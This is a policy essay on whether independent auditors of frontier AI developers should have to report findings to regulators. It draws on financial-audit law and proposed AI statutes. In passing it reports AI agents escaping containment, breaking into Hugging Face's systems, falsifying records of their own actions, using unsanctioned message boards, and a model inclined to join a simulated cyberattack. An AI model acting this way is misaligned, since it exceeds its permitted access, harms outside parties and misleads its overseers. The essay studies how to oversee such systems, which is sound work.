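India's penalty for the auditor of a listed company is about $5,000, which a large audit firm could easily afford to risk for an important client. South Africa's penalty is far more severe. According to Acts Online's *Auditing Profession Act, 2005 (Act No. 26 of 2005)*, the individual in charge of the audit commits the offence, even when the client has appointed a firm. Investors and creditors may also be able to sue an auditor who should have reported.

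### What South African auditors report

IRBA (2025) received 109 first reports between January and March 2025, a rate of about 436 a year, although one quarter may not be typical. It also received 108 second reports, which give the auditors' conclusions after they had heard from the client:

- 75 irregularities (69 percent) were continuing.
- 27 (25 percent) had stopped.
- 6 (6 percent) had never existed.

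The 75 continuing cases most often concerned breaches of the Companies Act, income tax law, the Pension Funds Act and the Unemployment Insurance Fund Act. Several others concerned value-added tax or higher education.

The Act's definition of an irregularity covers any unlawful act or omission by a company's managers that is likely to cause material loss or that materially breaches their duties to the company. It doesn't mention taxes, but failing to file a tax return is an unlawful omission, and the penalties could be large enough to count as a material loss. That is presumably how so many tax matters reach the auditors' regulator.

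Officials probably learn little from some of these reports, since a tax authority should already know which companies haven't filed their returns. But a breach of the Companies Act might be anything from late accounts to directors who keep borrowing when they know the company can't repay, so the subject of a report doesn't show whether it was minor. IRBA's quarterly figures also don't show what other regulators did with the 75 cases.

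There were few false alarms, which is encouraging because "reason to believe" is a fairly low threshold. But the auditor who made the first report also decides whether it was mistaken, and it is easy to tell whether a return has been filed. Auditors would probably make more mistakes in judging whether an AI developer's safeguards were adequate.

The 27 cases that had stopped are better evidence that the reports do some good. In each, the auditor had concluded that the company had taken adequate steps to deal with any loss, normally within 30 days of the first report. Some companies would have done so anyway, since auditors everywhere press clients to correct mistakes. Even so, most of the irregularities were continuing at the second report, so a regulator still needs to follow up after the client has had a month to respond.

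Both the broad trigger and the penalties for staying silent help explain the number of reports. An auditor who could go to prison for not reporting has good reason to report doubtful cases. IRBA also disciplines auditors who don't report, and its annual report, IRBA (2024), lists such failures among the misconduct in cases it concluded in 2023/24. In a survey by the South African Institute of Chartered Accountants (SAICA) (2026), 80 percent of respondents said that unlimited liability makes the profession less attractive, though this liability covers bad audits as well as missed reports.

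The duty has existed since April 2006, but IRBA published its first full report on irregularities only in November 2024. That report, IRBA (2024), was meant partly to embolden auditors. The government is now proposing wider reforms of audit oversight, which IRBA welcomes, according to Bizcommunity's *Treasury’s proposed legislation review marks new chapter for audit oversight*. These reforms would be a good opportunity to require the regulators who receive these cases to record whether each report gave them new information and whether they acted on it.

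Until they do, the South African figures can't establish that most reports are useful, but they do suggest that the fear of regulators receiving too many reports to handle is exaggerated. An office that receives 436 first reports a year has to read about eight a week. If only one in fifty exposed something serious that officials didn't know, that would be nearly nine discoveries a year, more than the total number of reports under section 10A. The comparison is rough because the American duty covers only public companies, while South Africa's also covers audits of many private companies and other organisations. A trigger as broad as South Africa's would probably produce far fewer reports in frontier AI, because there are only a handful of developers to audit.

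## Which findings should an AI auditor have to report?

The easiest triggers to apply are findings that an AI auditor can check against records: a false statement to an authority, an incident the developer failed to report, or obstruction of the audit. A duty limited to these would miss some of the worst dangers. The duty also needs a trigger that works while experts still disagree about how dangerous a model is, and that trigger is much harder to write.

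Recent law gives little guidance on which findings to report. California's SB 813, which the governor approved in September 2026, provides for a state agency to designate independent verification organisations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each organisation must report every year on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding, but it doesn't have to report what it finds at a developer.

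### Why the financial triggers don't fit

Auditors of banks and companies mostly report breaches of law, or problems large enough to matter to the accounts or threaten the client's survival. The savings bank that counted its pledged bonds had broken a rule, and everyone could agree on the size of the error.

An AI model may be dangerous without breaking any rule. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards for AI. The regulations generally require a company to have some kind of safety policy, but in some jurisdictions the policy need not be detailed. If auditors had to report only breaches of law, they would have little to report about a developer that wrote a weak policy and followed it.

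Financial impact is also a poor test of which findings an auditor should have to report. Under the U.S. Code, section 10A applies only if an illegal act has a material effect on the company's accounts. The FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so a 90-day violation could cost a developer $90 million. If the developer's annual revenue is $30 billion, that fine is 0.3 percent of it, which its accountants might well call immaterial.

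Experts may also disagree about how serious a finding is. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement on the key risks of AI, and that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental Anthropic model that showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated cyberattack. An auditor who saw only the results of the company's automated tests would have had nothing to report, because those tests did not detect severe misalignment in the model.

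Charnock and colleagues also come closest to proposing a trigger. They would have evaluators take serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases, such as potential legal violations and imminent threats to safety, to the government. But they don't say which criteria should trigger each step, so a legislature would have to work out most of the details.

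### Breaches and false statements

The most obvious findings to report are breaches of the law or of the developer's published framework, because auditors already check compliance. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a large developer that violated its framework would also break the law.

Developers write these promises themselves, and the trigger penalises those that write specific ones. An auditor can check a promise to monitor every AI agent inside the company much more easily than a promise of appropriate oversight. A developer could also change a promise it didn't want to keep, since the bill would let it modify its framework as long as it published a justification within 30 days.

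Regulators could set the standards instead. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare specific rules with broad principles. Rules are easier to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but leave developers less certain of what they must do. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, and probably adding more rules over time. In the early years, auditors would then have to report breaches of principles that no regulator or court had yet interpreted. The British requirement of material significance would at least spare auditors from reporting trivial breaches.

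An auditor needs less judgement to identify a false statement to an authority. The auditor compares what the developer told the authority with the records, and doesn't have to decide how dangerous the model is. A duty to report false statements can also cover models that the public never uses. California's SB 53, as Sidley explains, lets large developers give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and an auditor could check those too.

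This trigger shouldn't depend on whether the developer lied. The FRONTIER Act prohibits knowingly false statements in the report a developer publishes with a new model, but it excuses a developer that spoke reasonably and in good faith. That exception is sensible for fines but would be bad for reporting, because an honest mistake misleads the agency just as much as a lie.

The main objection to this trigger is that developers may respond by telling authorities less, for example by making vaguer claims. An auditor can easily show that a filter has never run for business customers, but would find it almost impossible to show that a developer was wrong to call its safeguards "robust". The trigger also doesn't cover dangers that the developer never mentioned.

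### Unreported incidents and obstruction

If the law already requires a developer to report critical safety incidents, an auditor who finds an unreported one should have to report it. The auditor only needs to establish that the incident happened and that the developer missed its deadline, so there should be few false alarms. But this requirement applies only after something has gone wrong, and its usefulness depends on how well the law defines an incident.

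Charnock and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI models bypassed restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Illinois would probably not count a similar break-in unless someone was hurt, while the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control but doesn't define the phrase. An auditor and a developer could therefore disagree about whether a model that briefly left its test environment was out of control.

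The broader definition is better for this purpose, because a near miss can expose a serious weakness before anyone gets hurt. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may press evaluators to leave a near miss out of a public summary on the grounds that it did no harm. A private report to an authority would avoid some of that pressure.

AI auditors should also have to report obstruction, as Australian company auditors already do. Otherwise a developer could avoid the other four triggers by keeping the relevant records from the auditor.

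A developer can refuse some requests without obstructing an audit. It may reasonably make an auditor read documents on its premises, or refuse to let the auditor copy files that would help someone steal a model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers should grant requests for further information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluator that reason. A legislature could build on this by requiring auditors to report a developer that lies to them, destroys records, or refuses a written request without giving a credible reason.

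Neither Charnock and colleagues nor the FRONTIER Act would make obstruction alone a reason for an urgent report. Under the bill, an IVO that is refused access could wait until its next regular report, up to six months away, to report the refusal, because referring violations to the US Attorney General is optional.

### What counts as a catastrophe?

Almost everyone would agree that an auditor should report an imminent catastrophe. It is harder to say what one is. The FRONTIER Act is unusually precise about the size of the harm. In the House of Representatives text, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of these outcomes in a single incident:

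- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The model must also do at least one of three things: (1) help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon by providing assistance that is not publicly available; (2) without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or (3) evade the control of its developer or user.

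This definition doesn't cover an incident that kills exactly 50 people, or a fault that harms 500 people in separate incidents, such as conversations in which a chatbot encourages self-harm. Brundage and colleagues include self-harm and addiction to AI among the risks that auditors should examine. The definition also excludes lost share value, so a cyberattack that did $200 million of damage and cut a company's market value by $5 billion wouldn't qualify. Rigging an election or spying on millions of people wouldn't qualify either, unless it led to enough injuries or damage. The bill also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity and from information already publicly accessible.

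Some of these exclusions are reasonable for a law on emergencies. A bigger problem is that the bill sets a numerical threshold for the harm but not for its probability, which only has to be high enough to make the risk "material". Suppose one fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people in the next year, and another is certain to kill 40. The expected number of deaths is 10 from the first fault and 40 from the second. The bill's definition could cover the first fault, if a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as material, but it could not cover the second.

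An IVO must refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce only if the model also fails to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent auditors could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it meets this standard, because one expects it to cure diseases and the other doesn't.

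The word "imminent" is less restrictive than it seems, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, that includes a risk that exists today, even if any attack is likely to be months away. This broad reading would be better for safety, since nobody can predict when a terrorist attack will happen. But an auditor worried about shutting down a client's main product would probably prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", so the drafters should say which meaning they intend.

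### Three findings

Consider three invented findings. The law in this example requires developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids false statements to the agency.

In the case of the false claim, the filter against biological weapons has never run for business customers, and management refuses to correct what it told the agency.

In the missing monitor case, the developer promises in its framework that a second AI system will watch every agent working inside the company. The newest model, which only employees use, has been editing research code for three weeks with no monitor watching it. Managers turn the monitor on one day after the auditor tells them it is off.

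In the case of the disputed test, the developer has promised in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that gives untrained people substantial help with biological weapons. The auditor's test suggests that a model already on sale gives that much help. The developer's biologists object that the test leaves out laboratory work, the hardest part, and other experts are divided. The auditor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model needs the extra safeguards, which it doesn't have.

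The table compares three reporting tests. Under the UK test, auditors must report when they reasonably believe that there may be a breach that may be of material significance to the regulator. The second test is Section 10A with effect on the accounts replaced by serious danger to the public. As written, Section 10A would probably not cover any of the three findings because they have little effect on the accounts. The third test is the FRONTIER Act's rule on imminent catastrophic risk.

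| Finding | UK test | Section 10A's logic, adapted | Imminent-catastrophe test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | Report: the agency is relying on a false statement | Report if the danger is serious, because management refused to act | Report only if the unfiltered model could materially help build a weapon |
| Missing monitor | Report, unless the lapse was minor and isolated | No report, because managers fixed it promptly | Probably no report |
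| Disputed test | Report: there may be a breach, and the regulator would want to investigate | No report, because a breach is unlikely | No report until the auditor determines that the risk exists |

All three tests could require the auditor to report the false claim, but under the imminent-catastrophe test the auditor must first work out what the model could do without its filter. Even if the model turned out to be harmless, the agency would want to know about the false claim, because it may be relying on other statements from the same managers.

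The UK test and section 10A differ on whether the auditor should still have to report the missing monitor if the developer quickly corrects the problem. Section 10A's approach is more convincing if this was a single oversight. But if the developer has forgotten the monitor on each of its last four models, the auditor should report it, since the next lapse may last longer.

The disputed test result may be the most dangerous of the three findings, yet only the UK test requires the auditor to report it. Under the other two, the auditor would in effect have to wait until the experts agree, which may not happen before someone misuses the model. Even the UK test applies only because the developer may have broken a promise in the framework. Without that promise, the auditor might be unable to identify a breach. A separate duty to report serious danger would fill that gap, provided it applied when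 the auditor reasonably believed that the danger *may* exist.

### How sure should the auditor be?

How confident an auditor should be before reporting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, mostly by taking up officials' and the developer's time, and a missed case does 50. If the probability that the problem is real is *p*, reporting has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, because it is a mistake only if the problem isn't real, and staying silent has an expected harm of 50*p*. Reporting is better when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than 1/51, or about 2 percent.

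In general, the auditor should report when the probability exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs:

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed case | Report above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

At a probability of 20 percent, the auditor with the disputed test should report if a missed case would do more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. Missing a weapon that could kill thousands of people would surely do that much more harm.

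The weight given to a missed case should reflect only the harm that a report would have prevented. If officials would act on only half of the correct reports, the 50 falls to 25 and the threshold rises to 1/26, or about 4 percent, which is still very low.

The simple calculation treats each report separately, but investigating false alarms takes time the regulator could spend on other reports. Suppose auditors have 20 strong suspicions in a year, each with a 30 percent chance of being right, and 100 weak ones, each with a 2 percent chance. On average, 6 of the strong suspicions and 2 of the weak ones are correct. Suppose also that the regulator has enough staff to investigate 30 reports.

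If auditors report only strong suspicions, the regulator investigates all 20 and finds 6 real problems. If auditors report everything and officials pick 30 of the 120 reports at random, the officials find only 2. The lower threshold would make the public less safe, even though each extra report looked worthwhile by itself. But if auditors state how confident they are, officials can investigate the 20 strong suspicions first and then 10 weak ones, and find slightly more than 6 real problems on average. A low threshold therefore works much better if each report includes the auditor's confidence and the reasons for it.

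A statute shouldn't say "2 percent", because auditors can't estimate these probabilities that precisely. The phrase "reasonably believes that there may be" better expresses a low threshold. The EU's AI Act uses similar language for businesses that use high-risk AI systems. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a business with "reason to consider" that a system may present a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system.

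The FRONTIER Act is less consistent about how certain a reporter must be. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. An IVO's deadline for referring an imminent catastrophic risk starts only when the IVO "determines" that the risk exists. The IVO can therefore wait for more certainty than the developer it is checking, even though its warning may come before anyone gets hurt. Using "reasonable belief" for both would be an easy improvement. Charnock and colleagues don't propose a degree of belief for reports to government.

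The bill offers a good way to handle disputed findings, because the Under Secretary may order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier results. A report about the disputed biological test could therefore lead to a second test, without the agency having to decide immediately whose experts are right. A mistaken report would do less harm if it led to a second test than if it led to an immediate ban, which supports a lower threshold for reporting.

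### Should the client get time to fix the problem?

Developers can sometimes fix serious problems quickly. Charnock and colleagues report that during METR's work at Anthropic, the company took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some of its AI agents' activity unmonitored. Requiring auditors to report every such bug immediately would produce a lot of paperwork about problems that had already been fixed.

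But the public shouldn't bear the risk while the developer works on a repair. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers a useful model, though it covers audits of contributions to AI research rather than reports to government. Contributors can appeal a finding, but any restrictions the audit imposed stay in force until the contributors fix the problem or the appeal changes the restrictions. The auditors check that any repair works.

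For the missing monitor, this would mean the developer stops the unmonitored agents on Monday, switches the monitor on by Tuesday and shows the auditor on Wednesday that it works. The auditor could then leave the matter for its next regular report if the lapse was isolated. But if the developer wanted to keep the agents running for three weeks while engineers worked on the monitor, the auditor should report at once.

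A developer should have to correct a false statement to the agency as well as fix the underlying problem. If the developer only turned on the filter for business customers tomorrow, its statement would become true, but the agency still wouldn't know that it had been false for months. The developer could reasonably have a day or two to correct the statement, because the correction would tell the agency what the auditor would otherwise have reported. The auditor would then need to see the correction and confirm that it was complete.

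Delay is unsafe in at least four situations:

1. Managers may have lied or may destroy evidence, so a warning could help them hide the problem.
2. The model could cause serious harm before the deadline, and the developer won't restrict it.
3. The developer is about to do something it can't undo, such as publishing a model's weights, which anyone could then copy.
4. The auditor will leave before the deadline and won't be able to check the repair.

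Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who visit only occasionally may not learn until their next visit whether a developer has dealt with a problem. They recommend continuous assessments, which would make a short correction period much safer. An auditor who comes once a year should report the problem before leaving if the developer hasn't finished fixing it.

The authority can also hear about a problem while the developer is fixing it. Under the EU's AI Act, a national authority that finds an AI system presents a risk must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. The FRONTIER Act similarly lets the Under Secretary read an IVO's report while the developer is preparing its response. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict the model even if a repair were available.

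Simultaneous reporting is the better choice for the disputed biological test, because the developer can't quickly resolve a disagreement among experts and the model is already on sale. The agency should get the auditor's result and the developer's objections together, then decide whether to order another test.

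## Would developers hide problems from an auditor who must report them?

Some developers probably would, especially problems that staff know about but that don't appear in any records. One of the largest uncertainties in the case for a reporting duty is how much less developers would tell their auditors. Under plausible estimates, the regulator would learn far more than it does now and the auditor would learn less. Whether the public would be safer would then depend largely on how often developers fix a problem after a private warning.

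### Problems that only staff can reveal

Suppose an auditor interviews an engineer about the system that monitors a developer's AI agents. The engineer answers every question accurately, then mentions that the monitor has been missing about a tenth of the agents' activity since a software update and that her team hopes to fix it by Friday. No document records the fault, so the auditor wouldn't have known to ask about it.

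If the law required the auditor to report such faults, a company lawyer would probably sit in on the interview, after advising the engineer to answer the questions and add nothing. The auditor would leave believing that the monitor worked, so the regulator wouldn't hear about the fault, and nobody outside the engineer's team would press for its repair.

This worry is greater for AI than for banking because most frontier developers can still refuse an audit, while banks can't. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much outside investigators can depend on the developer. In the summer of 2026, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI set the dates they could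 examine, and that the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The investigators had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask for the data they needed.

The visitors had planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and the set of agent transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found many of them forthcoming. An opponent of a reporting duty could fairly ask whether OpenAI would have been as generous if the law had required the visitors to report serious findings to a regulator.

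But OpenAI's cooperation already had limits, and a duty to report can't deprive an auditor of information that the client was never going to share. The agreed questions left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the security breach had gone. Agents had also been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, which was outside the agreed dates.

### What the access contracts allow

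Evaluators have slowly won more control over what they publish. METR did its first work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* explains that METR had no "right or responsibility" to disclose its findings to anyone outside the labs.

METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain gpt-oss, a model with freely downloadable weights, to make it dangerous. According to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. When OpenAI vetted the review before publication, METR kept its conclusions but removed a mention of differences between a draft and the final version of OpenAI's paper, because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential.

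The deleted passage was about METR's main remaining worry, that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for deciding when a model is dangerous. OpenAI told METR that it had internal thresholds but didn't share them. A regulator might have wanted to know about both the lack of published criteria and the unshared thresholds.

In the early 2026 pilot, the four participating companies had no right to approve METR's public report, and METR says the pilot involved more direct access to non-public information than earlier evaluations. Access and independence therefore increased together, which is some evidence against the idea that developers will give access only to evaluators they control.

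This is limited evidence, because the companies kept other protections. They could redact their own non-public information, and until they approved its release, they could withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR also admits that its need for good relationships affected its choices. It seldom pushed back on redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

A reporting duty would make a silent exit much less useful to a developer, because the auditor would still have to report what it had already seen. A nervous developer would have to protect itself earlier, by refusing the audit or narrowing it. Narrowing would be easy under current practice. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that they use outside assessments "where appropriate". By default, OpenAI gives assessors models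 and information that it intends to make public or put into production, and it gives deeper access when an evaluation requires it. A developer that wanted to tell its auditor less could decide more often that deeper access wasn't required.

### Compelling access and punishing lies

A legislature can stop developers from refusing, as Illinois will from 2028 and the FRONTIER Act would. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped containment, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026).

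After the same incident, two experts quoted by Common Dreams called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. They said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had needed OpenAI's consent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, such investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. A statute could grant all of this access and make the engineer attend an interview, but it couldn't make her bring up the monitor unprompted.

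The law can also punish people who mislead an auditor. Section 501 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, *Auditor's rights to information*, makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give a company's auditor information that is misleading on an important point. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Failing to answer the auditor promptly is also an offence, unless a prompt answer wasn't reasonably practicable, but it carries only a fine.

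The British offence is weak in practice because it doesn't cover the audited company itself. Olympus, the Japanese camera maker, hid losses in its accounts for 13 years. As Osborne Clarke's *Business crime* (2016) recounts, British prosecutors couldn't extradite the directors from Japan, so they charged Olympus and its British subsidiary Gyrus over documents that a director had given Gyrus's auditor. The two companies admitted the facts. But the courts held that the offence covers only the people whom an auditor is entitled to question, such as officers and employees, and prosecutors dropped the charges in November 2015. An AI law should name the developer as well as its staff, or the developer could escape punishment for a lie it benefited from.

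ICAEW's opinion article *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors* complains that successful prosecutions for this are very rare in Britain, while the SEC actively enforces the American rule. That rule, reproduced in Deloitte's *Regulation 13b-2*, forbids directors and officers to make materially false statements to the accountant or to omit certain material facts, so it can cover half-truths. SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* extended the ban on misleading or coercing an auditor to people acting under the direction of an officer or director, if they knew or should have known that their actions could make the financial statements materially misleading. A version for AI would have to refer to safety claims instead of financial statements.

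Both kinds of law deter lying much better than they encourage people to volunteer what they know. Once adapted, either could punish a manager who falsely told the auditor that the filter against biological weapons was running for every customer. Neither would punish the engineer for answering only the questions she was asked. Strict penalties might even make her say less, since someone who risks prison for a reckless answer has a good reason to say that she isn't sure.

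Auditors can partly make up for this by relying less on what people tell them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from lower levels where auditors depend heavily on the company's information to a highest level where they can rule out any significant deception by the company. But the top two levels aren't yet technically feasible. Auditors also need to check computer records, since Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of their transcripts the AI agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, apparently as small tests. For now, an AI auditor needs honest staff to explain which records exist and what is wrong with them.

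### A model with invented numbers

The table models 100 serious problems that a developer knows about. Every input is an assumption chosen to illustrate the trade-off. The model leaves out whistleblowers and the developer's own incident reports, so the regulator learns of a problem only through the audit.

| | Without a duty | With a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption: share of problems the developer discloses to the auditor | 80% | 50% |
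| Assumption: share of hidden problems the auditor finds | 30% | 30% |
| Assumption: share of the auditor's known problems that reach the regulator | 20%, because the client allows it | 90%, because the auditor reports them |
| Result: problems the auditor knows about | 86 | 65 |
| Result: problems the regulator knows about | about 17 | about 59 |

Without a duty to report, the developer discloses 80 problems and the auditor finds 30 percent of the other 20, so the auditor knows of 86. A fifth of those, about 17, reach the regulator. With a duty, the developer discloses about 50, and the auditor finds 15 more and reports 90 percent of the total. The auditor learns of about 21 fewer problems, but the regulator learns of about 41 more.

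Those 21 problems matter because an auditor can often get a problem fixed without the regulator's help. Suppose developers repair 90 percent of the problems the regulator knows about and none of the problems that neither the regulator nor the auditor knows about. If they also repair half of the problems that only the auditor knows about, the duty to report raises the number of repairs from about 50 to 56. If they repair 80 percent of that last group, the duty lowers the number from about 71 to 58. At about 60 percent, the number of repairs is the same with or without the duty.

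Assuming that nobody repairs a hidden problem understates how well the duty works, since the engineer's team was going to fix its monitor anyway. If developers quietly repaired a fifth of the hidden problems, private warnings would have to work about 66 percent of the time to match the duty. The comparison also counts only repairs, but a regulator that knows about a faulty monitor at one developer can ask the others whether they have the same fault.

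The count also treats every problem as equally dangerous. Developers are probably most likely to ignore a private warning when fixing the problem would be expensive or delay a release, and some of the most dangerous problems may be of this kind. If so, a duty to report would be worth more, unless developers also hid these problems most carefully.

The regulator's gain survives a surprisingly large loss of candour. If the developer disclosed nothing at all, the auditor would still find 30 problems and report 27, compared with 17 without a duty. Other changes could reverse the result:

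| Change to the assumptions | Auditor knows | Regulator knows |
|---|---|---|
| With a duty, the developer discloses nothing and the auditor finds only 10% of hidden problems | 10 | 9 |
| With a duty, the auditor reports only 20% of what it knows | 65 | 13 |
| Without a duty, the client lets 70% of known problems reach the regulator | 86 | 60 |

In the first case, the developer hides its problems so well that the auditor seldom finds them, which is why compulsory access matters so much. The second could happen if auditors were afraid to upset clients or if the trigger were very narrow, although a narrow trigger would also give clients less reason to hide things. In the third case, developers are already so open with the regulator that the duty adds nothing and only reduces candour. The duty stops helping the regulator once clients pass on about 68 percent of what their auditors know.

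A narrow trigger can also keep most conversations confidential. Suppose only 10 of the 100 problems are serious enough to report, and the developer becomes less open only about those. The auditor would then know about 84 problems, only 2 fewer than without a duty.

This works only if staff can tell which problems the auditor would have to report. An engineer who isn't sure whether a faulty monitor counts will probably treat it as reportable, and so might the lawyer with her. If everyone became guarded about everything, the auditor's total would fall back to 65. Before the interviews start, auditors could reduce this risk by showing staff examples of what an auditor must report and what an auditor may keep confidential.

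### Have clients told other auditors less?

The best evidence would be a comparison of what clients told their auditors before and after a duty to report began. Britain turned bank auditors' right to report into a duty in the 1990s, which was a good opportunity for such a comparison, but nobody seems to have published one for that change or for section 10A.

Auditors depend on their clients' candour, so the British accounting bodies' support for the duty in 1992 suggests that they didn't expect clients to stop being candid. But arguing for secrecy so soon after BCCI would have been awkward. The accountants who objected to the international ethics board's 2012 draft got their way before it took effect, so nobody could test any prediction about candour. Accountants on both sides also had their own liability to think about.

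A client like London Capital & Finance, which misled PwC's auditors, would probably have been no more open with an auditor who had no duty to report. The duty would do more harm with a well-meaning developer that has an embarrassing problem and wants an expert's opinion before deciding what to do. This harm would be hard to find by studying scandals, because such developers rarely cause them.

The number of reports in South Africa almost 19 years after the duty began shows that clients there haven't managed to hide everything. However, many of the continuing cases involved tax or company law, where an auditor can often find the breach in the files. An AI auditor can use similar evidence to check whether a filter ever ran, but depends much more on conversation to find out whether a test missed a dangerous ability. The South African figures provide little evidence about whether developers would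 hide problems in those conversations.

### What pilots report

The clearest evidence that people report more when they don't fear punishment comes from aviation. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground, but their warning hadn't reached the crew that crashed.

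The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon recognised that pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and removes the names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident. A recent record of violations rules out the waiver. The programme has received well over a million reports.

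The FAA handed the work to NASA because it assumed people would be less open with their regulator, which supports the objection to a reporting duty. The waiver supports the opposite view, that a regulator can persuade people to speak by giving up some punishment. Many American airlines also run schemes in which a committee that includes an FAA official reviews employees' reports. Employees still use these schemes, which suggests that they fear the penalty more than the regulator finding out.

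A pilot usually reports a mistake that is already over, and the public benefits mainly from the general lesson, so NASA can safely delete the pilot's name. But an AI auditor may report a danger that is still present in one company's product, and the regulator can't act without knowing which company it is. Besides taking voluntary reports, aviation requires operators to report accidents and certain serious incidents, and Brundage and colleagues count compulsory incident reporting among the reasons for the industry's strong safety record.

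### Rewarding early disclosure

A legislature could give developers a safe harbour modelled on the pilots' bargain, promising not to fine them for problems they disclose promptly. (Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbours, but for auditors and researchers.) To qualify, a developer would have to tell the auditor within, say, ten days of discovering the problem and before the auditor asked about it, and contain the danger immediately. As in aviation, the promise wouldn't cover deliberate or repeated violations. The auditor would still report anything that met the trigger, so the regulator would get the information even when it couldn't fine the developer.

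In the case of the missing monitor, a developer that noticed the lapse on Monday and told its auditor on Tuesday would pay nothing. If it waited until the auditor asked for the monitor's logs, it would get no protection. Computer records would help show when the developer first knew, but it might be hard to prove that an engineer had known for a month.

A safe harbour would probably do less to encourage disclosure among developers than among pilots. A pilot fears losing a licence, and the FAA can waive that penalty. A large developer can afford most fines and has more to fear from an order to withdraw its main product. A sensible legislature would not promise to leave a dangerous model on sale because its developer had disclosed the danger. It could promise that regulators would take prompt disclosure into account and, where safe, order a repair before resorting to suspension. Customers might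 still sue unless the law also limited their use of the disclosed information.

Individual employees need separate protection, because an engineer gains little when her employer avoids a fine. Under British company law, prosecutors can't use a person's compelled answers to an auditor as evidence against that person, except in a prosecution for misleading the auditor. A law on AI audits could copy this rule. The ICAEW article criticizes it as a "get out of jail free" card, and it may well make fraud harder to prosecute. But it would also let an engineer admit that she turned off a monitor without her admission being used to convict her, and prosecutors could still use the system's logs. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for AI safety, where an early admission could prevent an accident.

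Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest another reward, which is access to other developers' safety information. Only developers that contribute such information would receive it, and commercially sensitive details would go only to government. This could encourage developers to report near misses, which others would find useful. It would do less to encourage a company to report an embarrassing fault that is unique to it, and the leading developer might think it had little to learn from the rest.

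### A separate confidential adviser

The law could also let developers consult an outside adviser who has no duty to report. Staff could ask whether a strange test result was worrying, and the adviser could help them investigate it before anyone had to decide whether it must be reported. The auditor would be a different firm, so staff would know whether the person they were talking to had a duty to report.

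Developers might take every awkward problem to the adviser to hide it from the auditor. To prevent this, the law could protect the adviser's opinions but not the underlying facts. A developer could withhold a memo about how to repair the filter, but the auditor could still see the configuration records and ask staff whether the filter had ever run. The developer couldn't refuse to answer on the grounds that it had discussed the matter with its adviser.

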